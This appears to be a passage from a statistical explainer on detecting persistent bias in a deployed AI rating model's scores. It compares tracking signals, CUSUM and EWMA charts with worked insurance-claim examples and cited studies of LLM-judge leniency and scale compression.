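A mean signed error of zero can hide two large biases. Suppose half the claims are commercial and half are household, and the model rates commercial claims one point too low and household claims one point too high. These systematic errors cancel in the mean but add 1.0 to the variance, so they appear as noise in the formula. If the variance within each group is 3.0, the total is 4.0, the same as for the supposedly unbiased first version.

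Bias can also depend on the quality of the item. The leniency Khullar and colleagues measured was mainly toward faulty code. Even an AI judge with fixed error rates can be too generous on one set of answers and too harsh on another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If half the answers are correct, the judge will pass 60% of them. If 90% are correct, it will pass only 84%. The bias changes sign when 75% are correct.

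Some models pull their ratings towards the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on scoring drawings of clocks from 0 to 5, as clinicians do when screening for cognitive impairment. The models tended to score the worst drawings too high and the best too low. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the 597 drawings, so its overall accuracy gave little sign of this bias. Giving the models thirty scored examples covering the whole scale did not remove it.

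The remedy is to calculate the mean signed error separately for each kind of item, or to fit a line that predicts the signed error from the reference value:

signed error = *a* + *c* × (reference value − 5)

Here *a* is the expected error on a mid-scale item, and *c* is the change in that error per additional point of true risk. If *c* is −0.3, the model underrates an item at 9 by 1.2 points more than an item at 5. Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, found a slope of this size in 134 Dutch economic forecasts, where the predicted changes averaged 70% of the actual ones. A straight line can miss a bias confined to one end of the scale, so the operator should also tabulate the mean error at each level of true risk. Each level then has fewer audits, and monitoring more levels produces more false alarms.

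Errors in the reference values can produce a negative slope even when the model has no such bias. If a reviewer happens to rate a claim too high, the reference value goes up and the signed error goes down. Suppose the model is always right, and the standard deviation is 2.0 for the true risks and 1.0 for the reviewer's random errors. The fitted slope will be −1.0² ÷ (2.0² + 1.0²), or −0.2, and the model will seem to pull ratings towards the middle.

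A second, independent reviewer can solve this problem. The operator calculates the signed error from the first reviewer's rating and fits the line against the second reviewer's rating. Independent mistakes then no longer create a slope, although in this example they would shrink a real one by a fifth. The method can't detect a bias that both reviewers share. Abdoli and colleagues had one expert grade each answer, so they could not measure this noise, and they suspected that their Egyptian and Iraqi experts differed in leniency.

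Noisy human scores may account for some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found at the ends of the scale, but they don't explain why the language models gave so few scores of 0 and 5. Image models trained on human scores used those extremes about as often as the human scorers did.

Fitting the line against the reference value doesn't work for probabilities. Any estimate between 0 and 1 is too high for a patch that fails and too low for one that passes, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a negative slope. The operator should group these judgments by the forecast, as Murphy did, or by something known in advance, such as the type of task.

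### Uneven steps and ceilings

Averaging signed errors treats every step on a rating scale as equal. On a 0–10 risk scale, going from 3 to 4 might add $1,000 to the expected cost of a claim, while going from 8 to 9 adds $50,000. A model that rates one claim 4 instead of 3 and another 8 instead of 9 has a mean signed error of zero, yet it understates the total expected cost by $49,000. If the operator knows the costs, converting the ratings to expected costs before subtracting is better.

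Often no such conversion exists, because the ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they rank items without fixing the distances between them. The operator can then count how many ratings are too high and how many are too low. Renumbering the scale doesn't change these counts as long as the order stays the same, but the counts don't measure the size of each error.

Counting the errors that cross an important cut-off can also show their direction. In the clock test, a score of 3 or below indicates possible impairment. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had similar average absolute errors, 0.67 and 0.75 points, but GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% of the drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5, while GPT-5.4 flagged 55%. GPT-5.4 also missed 3% of the drawings that humans had scored 3 or below, compared with 12% for GPT-5, so its errors at the cut-off had shifted towards lower scores.

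The ends of a scale force errors to one side. On a scale that stops at 10, a claim with a reference value of 10 can't receive a rating that is too high. If a model's random errors have a standard deviation of 2.0 and it records anything above 10 as 10, its mean signed error will be −0.8 for claims at 10, −0.4 for claims at 9 and −0.2 for claims at 8. More very risky claims would therefore make the mean signed error more negative, even though the model's errors averaged zero before the cutoff.

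A grading scheme can have the same effect even without an obvious upper limit. In the study by Abdoli and colleagues, the experts listed penalties only for mistakes they had found in an answer. An AI judge could award too many points by overlooking a listed mistake, but it couldn't deduct points for an unlisted one. Some of the measured leniency may therefore come from the scheme.

A scale's upper limit can also hide drift. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale. Responses that GPT-4 preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, and those it rejected scored only slightly lower. If a judge already gives half of all essays the top grade and then becomes half a point more lenient, the mean signed error can rise by only about a quarter of a point. An operator who also tracks the share of top grades can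 see when scores have little room left to rise.

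## What does a forecaster's tracking signal show when applied to a model's ratings?

A tracking signal moves away from zero when most signed errors fall on one side. It can reveal a large shift in a model's ratings within a few audits, but it is much less reliable for a small bias. This is because forecasters set the usual alarm limits for forecasts that adjust after every error, which a deployed model with fixed weights doesn't do.

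### The two classic signals

A company that forecasts demand for thousands of products can't have a person check every forecast, so forecasters designed signals that a computer could update after each new sales figure. A widely used forecasting method was *exponential smoothing*, which moves each forecast part of the way towards the latest figure. Robert G. Brown developed it from a wartime method for tracking submarines, as Gardner (2005) recounts in *Exponential smoothing*. The older of the two signals is also Brown's:

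Brown's signal = sum of signed errors ÷ mean absolute deviation

The *mean absolute deviation* (MAD) is the forecasters' name for the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs.

D. W. Trigg proposed the other signal in 1964. It uses two running averages in which older errors gradually lose weight:

smoothed error = α × latest signed error + (1 − α) × previous smoothed error

smoothed absolute error = α × latest absolute error + (1 − α) × previous smoothed absolute error

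Trigg's signal = smoothed error ÷ smoothed absolute error

The smoothing constant α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the latest error has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. Positive and negative errors cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator, so the signal lies between −1 and 1. It approaches −1 when nearly all the recent errors are negative.

Suppose eight audits of the insurance model give the signed errors below. The smoothed error starts at 0. The smoothed absolute error starts at 1.6, which is the expected absolute error when the standard deviation is 2.0, because the mean absolute deviation (MAD) of normally distributed errors is about 0.798 standard deviations. *A Comparison of Demand Forecasting Techniques* (Coventry, 1971) uses this ratio.

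| Audit | Signed error | Sum | MAD so far | Brown's signal | Smoothed error | Smoothed absolute error | Trigg's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.00 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 1.54 | −0.06 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | 1.50 | +0.7 | +0.11 | 1.59 | +0.07 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | 2.00 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 1.73 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 1.50 | −1.3 | −0.18 | 1.55 | −0.12 |
| 5 | −2 | −4 | 1.60 | −2.5 | −0.36 | 1.60 | −0.23 |
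| 6 | +1 | −3 | 1.50 | −2.0 | −0.23 | 1.54 | −0.15 |
| 7 | −3 | −6 | 1.71 | −3.5 | −0.50 | 1.69 | −0.30 |
| 8 | −2 | −8 | 1.75 | −4.6 | −0.65 | 1.72 | −0.38 |

Whether this counts as an alarm depends on the signal and the limit. At the eighth audit, Brown's signal exceeds the default limit of 4 in SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, a guide to business software, but not the rule of thumb of 6 that Blocher, Mabert and colleagues (2004) give in *Forecasting*. Trigg's signal is also below its customary limit, which Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* puts at 0.5 for a smoothing constant of 0.1.

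The evidence of bias is weak. The sum of eight independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 2.0, has a standard deviation of 5.7, so an unbiased model would produce a sum at least 8 points from zero about 16% of the time.

Some forecasters reverse the sign of every error, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did, and some ignore the sign of the finished signal. An operator needs that sign to tell whether a model has become too lenient or too harsh.

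The other problem is that forecasting papers use the name "CUSUM" for different methods. In *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques...* (1964), Harrison and Davies applied the cumulative-sum methods of process control to sales forecasts. Later papers often use the same name for Brown's plain sum, which has neither the allowance nor the restart of Page's chart. Those papers' results for a "CUSUM" are therefore little guide to how Page's chart would perform.

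### Which signal detects a change sooner?

Which signal works better for sales forecasts depends on the size of the change and on how one measures performance. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, compared the plain sum of forecast errors with Trigg's smoothed error. For each setting, Gardner simulated 1,000 series of sales that varied around a constant level, forecast them by exponential smoothing, and raised the level at period 21. The alarm limits gave a false alarm about every 100 periods when the level did not change. When the smoothing constants for the forecasts and the signals were both 0.1, the limits were 6.325 for the sum and 0.466 for the smoothed error.

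| Step, in standard deviations | Mean periods to alarm, plain sum | Mean periods to alarm, smoothed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The sum detected the smallest step about three times as fast, while the smoothed error was slightly faster for large ones. Gardner's explanation is that the plain sum never discards the early errors, whereas the smoothed error gradually forgets them. After a step, the forecast closes a tenth of the remaining gap each period, so the errors shrink. On average, the smoothed error rises to 39% of the step after nine or ten periods and then falls back towards zero. For a step of half a standard deviation, Trigg's signal therefore peaks at about 0.24, roughly half its limit. If random errors don't push it over the limit around that time, the signal returns to normal and the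 step may go unnoticed for a long time.

Gardner got better results when the signal used a smaller smoothing constant than the forecast. Reducing the signal's constant to 0.05 cut the smoothed-error signal's delay in detecting the smallest step from 56.9 periods to 38.9. Making the forecasts adapt faster lengthened the delay. With a constant of 0.3 in the forecasts and 0.1 in the signal, it was 78.8 periods, not much less than the 100 between false alarms.

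In *Dominant tracking signals* (1988), McClain reached the opposite conclusion, that the smoothed error was substantially better than the plain sum. McClain argued that earlier performance measures were inadequate, that published limits could give false-alarm rates far from the stated ones, and that better smoothing constants improved the signals considerably. Earlier, in *Automatic monitoring of forecast errors* (1983), Gardner had made the choice depend on the smoothing constant, recommending the smoothed error when it was 0.1 and the plain sum when it was higher.

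Gardner's 1985 results show how much the choice of measure can matter. For a step of one standard deviation, the average delay before detection was 12.7 periods with the smoothed error and 8.4 with the sum. The standard errors imply that the delays had a standard deviation of about 27 periods for the smoothed error and about 4 for the sum. The smoothed error must have caught many steps quickly and missed a few for a very long time. Those few greatly raise the average delay but hardly change the share of steps detected within, say, ten periods.

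*The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring* (1995), which also used exponential-smoothing forecasts, compared methods by speed of detection and favored yet another method, a chart of individual errors. This chart was the most likely to detect a step early, whatever the step's size. That makes sense for a forecast that adapts, because the error is largest immediately after the step. Sweet and Wilson (1989) note in *Renewal-Theoretic Considerations in Evaluation of Forecast Monitoring Schemes* that researchers also disagreed about how to define a run length. The result can depend on whether the count begins when the signal restarts or after it has been running for some time.

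None of these rankings applies directly to a frozen model, because they all come from forecasts that partly correct themselves after a change. That correction weakens the smoothed error and, less obviously, limits how large the plain sum grows.

### Why the plain sum fails for a frozen model

Blocher and colleagues write exponential smoothing as a reaction to the last error:

next forecast = current forecast − α × signed error

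Applying this rule repeatedly subtracts α times every error from the first forecast. Rearranging gives the sum of all the errors so far:

sum of signed errors = (first forecast − next forecast) ÷ α

If α is 0.1 and the forecast has risen from 100 to 110, the errors add up to exactly −100, however many periods have passed. As long as the forecasts stay within a limited range, so does the sum. When sales move to a new level, the forecast follows and so does the sum. If sales shift by half a standard deviation, the average sum moves by five standard deviations, or about six MADs. That is close to Gardner's limit of 6.325, and random variation then carries the sum past it.

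A frozen model's next rating doesn't depend on its last error. If the errors are independent and average zero, their sum is a *random walk*, a term JMP also uses for the plain cumulative sum of an unchanged process. The standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of errors, as Nau explains in *Notes on the random walk model*. The table compares the two cases for a standard deviation of 2.0, with a forecast that starts at the right level.

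| Errors added | Standard deviation of the sum, exponential smoothing (α = 0.1) | Standard deviation of the sum, frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 63 |

A limit of 4 MADs is 6.4 points here, or 3.19 standard deviations of a single error. A random walk takes roughly 3.19², or 10, steps on average to move that far from its starting point. The true average is somewhat higher because the sum jumps past the limit. The usual correction adds 0.58 standard deviations to the distance, which gives 3.77², or about 14 audits.

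At twenty audits a day, an unbiased model would therefore set off more than one false alarm a day. A model with a bias of −0.5 would set off the alarm after about 11 audits on average, so the alarm would hardly distinguish the biased model from the unbiased one. Gardner's limit of 6.325 would also give false alarms too often. It gave one every 100 periods with exponential smoothing, but would give one about every 32 audits with a frozen model.

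In *An analysis of a widely used version of the CUSUM tracking signal* (2014), Ravi confirmed that this kind of signal can indicate bias in unbiased forecasts when the errors are independent and normally distributed. SAP's software resets the sum when the forecasting model changes or restarts. If an operator investigates an alarm, finds nothing and doesn't reset the sum, the signal may stay beyond the limit for a long time even though the model is unbiased.

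Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer, but the time taken to detect a bias then depends largely on random errors from before the bias began. A limit of about 39 MADs, or 62 points, would give one false alarm per 1,000 audits if the sum restarted at zero after each alarm. A bias of −0.5 would then take about 126 audits to move the sum from zero to the limit. But the sum is seldom at zero when the bias begins, and with limits this wide it is typically 26 points away. Detection takes about 178 audits if the sum starts at +26 and about 75 if it starts at −26.

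Even a bias that the operator has accepted will eventually trigger the alarm. If that baseline is −0.05 points per audit, 1,000 audits will add −50 to the sum. The operator should subtract the baseline from each signed error before adding it to the sum or computing Trigg's signal.

Some operators do correct their models, for example by adding an adjustment to each rating and revising that adjustment after every audit. If they revise it by the smoothing rule above, Gardner's results are relevant again, because the errors left after correction behave like those of a self-correcting forecast. But the adjustment then measures bias more directly than any tracking signal. If it has risen from 0 to +0.5, the model's uncorrected ratings have probably become about half a point too low.

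### How Trigg's signal behaves on a frozen model

Gardner's main objection to the smoothed error doesn't apply to a frozen model, because the model's errors stay biased after a shift and the signal doesn't drift back towards zero. In the running example, the smoothed error settles around −0.5 and the smoothed absolute error around 1.65, so Trigg's signal is near −0.30.

Noise makes the bias hard to detect. Coventry shows that smoothing multiplies the variance of independent errors by α ÷ (2 − α) in the long run. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the smoothed error is therefore 2.0 × √(0.1 ÷ 1.9), or 0.46 points. Dividing by the typical error converts this to about 0.28 units of Trigg's signal. The bias has moved the signal by only about one standard deviation of this noise, and the signal's average is still well inside the limit of 0.5. The signal is beyond the limit about 24% of the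 time for the biased model and about 8% of the time for the unbiased one.

A smaller constant averages over more audits and reduces noise. In the table, the alarm limit is three standard deviations of the signal for an unbiased model. The last column gives the number of audits after which the smoothed error has moved, on average, 90% of the way to its new level.

| Smoothing constant | Standard deviation of the signal, no bias | Three-standard-deviation limit | Average signal with a bias of −0.5 | Audits to move 90% of the way |
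|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.86 | −0.30 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 45 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 114 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 | −0.30 | 229 |

The average signal ends up beyond this limit only with a constant of 0.01, and it takes about 208 audits, or ten days, to cross it. Individual runs cross earlier or later because of noise. The operator also has to change the limit along with the constant, because the signal would almost never reach a limit left at 0.5.

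The starting values matter when the constant is this small. After 100 audits, the initial estimate of the MAD still has a weight of 37%. Gardner warns against very small constants without a good initial estimate, since a poor one can cause extra false alarms or delay detection. An operator can avoid much of this risk by estimating the MAD from a few hundred audits before monitoring begins.

### When a tracking signal is still useful

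A tracking signal has no units, so it is convenient for comparing many models. Blocher and colleagues point out that a company can use the same limits for every product. Likewise, an operator might have one model that rates risk from 0 to 10, another that grades essays from 0 to 100, and a third that estimates probabilities. If the operator computes Trigg's signal with the same constant for all three, a single dashboard can show which model's recent errors are most one-sided. Brown's signal is less suitable because its random variation depends on how many audits each model has had.

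The dashboard should also show the mean signed error in the original units. If the standard deviation of the insurance model's errors doubled to 4.0, a bias of −0.5 would give a Trigg signal of about −0.16 instead of −0.30. The bias would look smaller, but it would still lower the day's total recorded risk by 500 points.

Trigg's signal also gives a fast warning of a large shift. Suppose a faulty update makes every rating two points (one standard deviation) too low. With a constant of 0.1, the signal would pass 0.5 after about seven audits on average, or about three if the ratings were six points too low. Hospital laboratories have used the signal for a similar problem, in which an instrument's readings drift from the known values of control samples. In *Trend Detection in Control Data*, Cembrowski, Toren and colleagues (1975) tuned Trigg's method on simulated trends and then used it on laboratory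 analyzers, where it uncovered important trends.

A single large mistake can set off either signal. If a reviewer enters 10 for a claim that deserved 1, the nine-point error stays in Brown's sum until someone resets it. In Trigg's signal, with a constant of 0.1, the error's weight falls by more than half within seven audits.

Gardner recommended the smoothed error for slow-moving or inexpensive stock, where a small change in demand isn't worth a review. The same reasoning applies to ratings that only affect, for example, the order in which staff read routine messages. For a model that sets reserves or decides which claims a specialist sees, a half-point bias matters, and an operator using Trigg's signal with its usual settings could easily miss it.

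## How does a CUSUM chart catch a small persistent bias?

A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of signed errors. At each audit it subtracts a small allowance, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The total stays low while the model is unbiased and climbs once the bias exceeds the allowance. In the running example, a chart that gives one false alarm per 1,000 audits detects the half-point bias after about 83 audits, or four days.

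### Page's recursion

Page's 1954 chart for understated risk follows this rule:

S = max(0, previous S − signed error ÷ sd − *k*)

Here *sd* is the standard deviation of the signed errors and *k* is the allowance. S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold *h*. Understated risk gives a negative error, so subtracting the error raises S. A mirror-image chart detects overstated risk:

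T = max(0, previous T + signed error ÷ sd − *k*)

Subtracting the allowance *k* at each audit keeps S from wandering the way Brown's plain sum does. S falls on average unless the model understates risk by more than *k* standard deviations.

The restart stops a long unbiased period from delaying a later alarm. With an allowance of 0.125 and no restart, 1,000 unbiased audits would bring the total to about −125. The half-point bias would then take another 1,000 audits to bring the total back to zero.

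The table shows both charts for the eight audits used earlier for the tracking signals, with a standard deviation of 2.0 and an allowance of 0.125. At the first audit, the error of −1 adds 0.5 to S, and subtracting the allowance leaves 0.375. At the second audit, S would fall to −0.75, so it restarts at zero.

| Audit | Signed error | Step in S | S | Step in T | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +0.375 | 0.375 | −0.625 | 0 |
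| 2 | +2 | −1.125 | 0 | +0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | −3 | +1.375 | 1.375 | −1.625 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.125 | 1.250 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | +0.875 | 2.125 | −1.125 | 0 |
| 6 | +1 | −0.625 | 1.500 | +0.375 | 0.375 |
| 7 | −3 | +1.375 | 2.875 | −1.625 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | +0.875 | 3.750 | −1.125 | 0 |

Brown's tracking signal had already passed one of its usual limits at the eighth audit. S is only 3.75, far below the threshold of about 13.2 that suits this example. If the errors kept averaging −1, S would rise by 0.375 per audit and cross the threshold after about 25 more audits.

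### Where the allowance comes from

The best allowance follows from comparing two explanations of the same errors. Let *z* be the amount by which a rating understates the risk, in standard deviations, so *z* is 1 for a rating two points too low. If the model is unbiased and its errors follow a bell curve, *z* has a mean of 0. If the mean has shifted by δ standard deviations, *z* has a mean of δ. The probability of a particular *z* under the shifted curve, divided by its probability under the unshifted one, is the *likelihood ratio*:

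e^(−(*z* − δ)² ÷ 2) ÷ e^(−*z*² ÷ 2) = e^(δ*z* − δ² ÷ 2)

The logarithm of one audit's likelihood ratio is δ(*z* − δ ÷ 2). If the errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing every logarithm by δ changes only the scale of the total, and each audit then adds *z* − δ ÷ 2. This is the step in Page's chart, where *k* is half the standardized shift the operator wants to catch. For the half-point bias, δ is 0.25, so *k* is 0.125.

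*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that, because of the restart, S equals the largest total over all possible starting dates. The chart therefore compares "no change" with a change at whichever date best fits the errors, so the operator doesn't have to guess the date. When the alarm sounds, the date of the first audit after S was last zero is an estimate of when the change began.

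When the chart reaches a threshold of 13.15, the likelihood ratio is e^(0.25 × 13.15), so the errors since the best-fitting date are about 27 times as probable with the half-point bias as without it. A search over many dates will sometimes find a one-sided run of errors by chance, so this ratio doesn't mean the odds of a real bias are 27 to 1.

### How good is the chart?

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, defined the best alarm rule as the one with the shortest worst-case mean delay among all rules with at least a given average run length (ARL) between false alarms. In the worst case, the change happens at the least favourable time and follows the least favourable errors. Lorden proved that Page's chart approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become ever rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*,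 proved that the chart is exactly optimal by this definition, even when false alarms are not extremely rare. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, proved the same result differently.

These proofs assume that the errors are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change happens all at once. Operators rarely know any of this exactly. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so other charts can detect a change faster in more favourable cases.

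Correlation between successive errors can make false alarms much more frequent. In *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, Bourazas (2026) describes a chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 readings. If half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next, the chart gives one every 38 readings. The usual remedy is to predict each error from earlier ones and chart the difference between the actual and predicted errors. Auditing a random sample of a day's 1,000 items reduces the correlation between neighbouring items' errors, but it doesn't help if one reviewer is unusually strict for a whole day.

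### Designing the chart

In 1985 the statistician David Siegmund published a formula for the average run length (ARL) of a one-sided chart. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it for its simplicity:

ARL = (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

Here Δ is the actual standardized shift minus *k*, so it is the average step in S before any restart. The term *b* is *h* + 1.166, where the 1.166 corrects for S moving in jumps. When Δ is zero, the ARL is *b*².

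For the running example, a threshold of 13.15 makes *b* equal to 14.316.

- With no bias, Δ is −0.125, and the ARL is (35.84 − 3.58 − 1) ÷ 0.03125, or 1,000 audits. At twenty audits a day, that is one false alarm every 50 days.
- With a bias of −0.5, Δ is +0.125, and the ARL is (0.03 + 3.58 − 1) ÷ 0.03125, or 83 audits, which take just over four days.

Siegmund's formula is accurate at such small allowances. For an average of one false alarm per 1,000 readings, Bourazas's design table gives thresholds of 14.764 for an allowance of 0.10 and 8.585 for 0.25. With those thresholds, the formula gives averages of 1,000 and 1,001 readings per false alarm.

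During those four days, the model rates about 4,200 items and understates their total risk by about 2,100 points. The three-standard-deviation rule for single errors would take 281 audits on average to raise an alarm, and it would give false alarms nearly three times as often as the CUSUM chart.

The delay of 83 audits is for a bias that begins when S is at zero, which Veeravalli and Banerjee show is the worst starting point. S is often somewhat above zero by chance, and the average delay is then closer to 70 audits.

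Running the mirror chart as well adds its false alarms to the first chart's, so two charts with an ARL of 1,000 each give a false alarm every 500 audits on average. Raising both thresholds to about 15.7 restores the combined ARL to 1,000 but lengthens the detection delay to 103 audits. The plain sum with the same false-alarm rate took 126 audits when it started at zero, and 178 when chance had already moved it in the direction opposite to the bias.

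A single demonstration can make the chart look faster than it usually is. Bourazas simulated ten ordinary samples of five readings each, then ten more after shifting the mean by 0.2 standard deviations. No sample mean crossed the three-standard-deviation limits, but a CUSUM chart raised an alarm at the third sample after the shift. The later sample means happened to average about three times the simulated shift. Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of about 22 samples for the same chart and shift.

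### What the allowance leaves undetected

An allowance of 0.125 standard deviations is a quarter of a point on the risk scale. If the model understates risk by less than that, S still falls on average and can reach the threshold only by chance. The table shows the mean number of audits until an alarm at the running example's threshold and at a higher one that makes false alarms ten times rarer.

| Bias, in points | Threshold 13.15 | Threshold 21.9 |
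|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| −0.10 | 481 | 2,430 |
| −0.25 | 205 | 532 |
| −0.50 | 83 | 153 |
| −1.00 | 35 | 58 |
| −2.00 | 16 | 26 |

Raising the threshold less than doubles the delay for the half-point bias, but makes the delay for a bias of −0.1 five times as long. With a delay of 2,430 audits, the smaller bias would last four months and lower total recorded risk by about 12,000 points. *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* (Han and Tsung, 2005) proves the same contrast as a theorem. For high thresholds, the delay grows in proportion to the threshold if the shift exceeds the allowance, but exponentially if the shift is smaller than the allowance.

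The lower threshold detects a small bias of −0.1 sooner, but alarms occur only about twice as often with that bias as with none, so a single alarm is weak evidence that the bias exists.

Choosing *k* is therefore partly a decision about how much bias to tolerate. Someone who understands the consequences should set that limit in points or dollars before anyone converts it to standard deviations. If a bias of −0.1 would leave an insurer's reserves too low, the operator needs a smaller allowance and must accept longer delays, more audits or more false alarms. The operator also needs the mirror chart, because the one-sided chart is almost insensitive to bias in the opposite direction. If the model began to overstate risk by half a point, S would take about 160,000 audits on average to cross the lower threshold.

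*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses a chart with an explicit tolerance to monitor the gap between groups in how often a model gives them a favourable decision. Only the part of the gap above 0.11 accumulates, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 0.1. A constant gap of 0.10 would never trigger the alarm, while a constant gap of 0.13 would trigger it at the sixth observation. The study tested the chart on simulated drift and observed no drift in production.

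### Gradual drift

Siegmund's formula applies to a sudden step, after which the bias stays constant. A gradual drift is at first smaller than the allowance. If the mean signed error falls by 0.01 points a day, it takes 25 days to reach −0.25, and until then S still falls on average. By that point the model has understated total risk by about 3,100 points, more than the sudden half-point bias produces in the average time before an alarm. The alarm will often sound sooner by chance, since even an unbiased model triggers one every 50 days on average.

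Once the drift exceeds the allowance, the chart accumulates the evidence, as long as the baseline stays fixed. If the operator recalculated the accepted mean from each month's audits, a slow drift would move the baseline along with the errors, and the difference between them might never exceed the allowance.

Han and Tsung studied changes that vary at first and then settle. Their chart had an allowance of 0.5 and gave one false alarm per 870 readings. The average delay was 85 readings for a shift that began at 1.25 standard deviations and quickly shrank to 0.31, and 94 readings for one that began at 0.25 and rose to 0.31. The final size mattered far more than the path, but both shifts settled within a few readings, so the results provide little evidence about drifts that last for months.

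Another chart tested, which estimates the size of the shift from the data, took 94 readings to detect the rising shift, the same as the CUSUM chart. An operator who doesn't know how large a bias to expect could use this chart, but it showed no clear advantage for small shifts at this false-alarm rate.

### Yes-or-no judgments

Some models decide only whether something passes. Suppose the insurance model clears claims or refers them to a specialist, and it wrongly clears 5% of the audited claims. The operator wants to know if this rate rises to 10%. The chart now counts errors instead of measuring their size:

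S = max(0, previous S + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is 1 for a wrong clearance and 0 for anything else. The likelihood ratio again determines the allowance, and Bourazas's formula gives

*k* = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ÷ ln(19 ÷ 9) = 0.072

The 19 and 9 come from the odds, which are 1 to 19 at an error rate of 5% and 1 to 9 at 10%. Each wrong clearance raises S by 0.928 and every other audit lowers it by 0.072, so S rises on average when the error rate is above 7.2%. With one false alarm per 1,000 audits, the same approximation gives a mean delay of roughly 100 audits. S can take only certain values, so the operator can't set the false-alarm rate exactly.

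A second chart should count wrong referrals. If wrong clearances become more common and wrong referrals don't, the model has become more lenient. If both increase equally, the model makes more mistakes but its directional bias is unchanged.

### The EWMA chart

The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) chart plots the smoothed error from Trigg's signal without dividing it by the smoothed absolute error. It raises an alarm when the smoothed error is more than *L* × sd × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ)) from zero in either direction, where λ is the smoothing constant. The operator chooses λ and *L* together to get the required false-alarm rate.

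Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compared EWMA and CUSUM charts and found "little practical difference" in their run lengths. One of their settings, with λ at 0.03 and *L* at 2.437, suits the running example. With it, the EWMA chart gives a false alarm every 500 readings and detects a shift of 0.25 standard deviations after 77. The pair of CUSUM charts with thresholds of 13.15 has the same false-alarm rate and detects the shift after 83. On the risk scale, the EWMA limits are 0.6 points either side of zero. A bias of −0.5 brings the smoothed error close to the lower limit, and noise soon pushes it past.

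The charts differ more in their worst cases. Lucas and Saccucci set both charts to give one false alarm per 465 readings, then introduced a shift of one standard deviation. Starting from the target, the EWMA chart took an average of 10.1 readings to detect the shift and the CUSUM chart took 10.4. If the smoothed error was near the opposite limit when the shift occurred, the EWMA chart took 13.3. The CUSUM chart's worst case is still 10.4, because the restart keeps its sum from going below zero.

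The EWMA chart is easier to read because its height estimates the recent bias in points, but the CUSUM chart protects better against an unlucky start. An operator who already uses one of them successfully has little reason to switch.

Either chart can react to a single bad entry. The reviewer's nine-point typing error from the tracking-signal example would raise S by 4.375, a third of the way to the threshold. Lucas and Saccucci describe a rule that excludes a single reading beyond four standard deviations but triggers an alarm after two in a row. They don't recommend it for routine use, because outliers are a sign of trouble that someone should investigate.

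### Choosing the baseline

Everything so far assumes that the operator knows what the mean signed error should be. Using the average from the first few weeks after release as the baseline can hide a bias that was already present. If the model understated risk by half a point in those weeks, the baseline would be −0.5, and the chart would not detect the error.

The safer baseline is zero, or a bias the operator has deliberately accepted, because the early audits can then test the model against that standard. Lucas and Saccucci describe a *head start*, which starts the chart partway to its threshold. They use it because faults are more likely at the start or after a failed repair. If S starts at half the threshold of 13.15, the delay in detecting the half-point bias falls from 83 audits to about 57, while the mean time to the first false alarm falls only from 1,000 audits to about 920.

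An operator who has accepted the model's existing bias must still estimate it, and small errors in the estimate affect both false alarms and detection. With 400 audits, the standard error of the mean is 0.1 points. If the estimate is 0.1 points too high, the unchanged model appears to have a bias of −0.1, and false alarms come every 481 audits instead of every 1,000. If it is 0.1 points too low, they come every 2,350 audits, but the half-point bias takes 112 audits to detect. Even with 1,000 audits, an estimate one standard error from the truth would give a false alarm every 620 audits if it is too high or every 1,690 if it is too low, and about a third of estimates are further off.

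A wrong standard deviation has a similar effect. If the operator uses 1.8 when the true value is 2.0, false alarms come about every 580 audits. The noise can also change after monitoring begins. If the standard deviation rose from 2.0 to 3.0, an unbiased model would set off the alarm about every 186 audits, so an alarm alone doesn't prove a directional bias.

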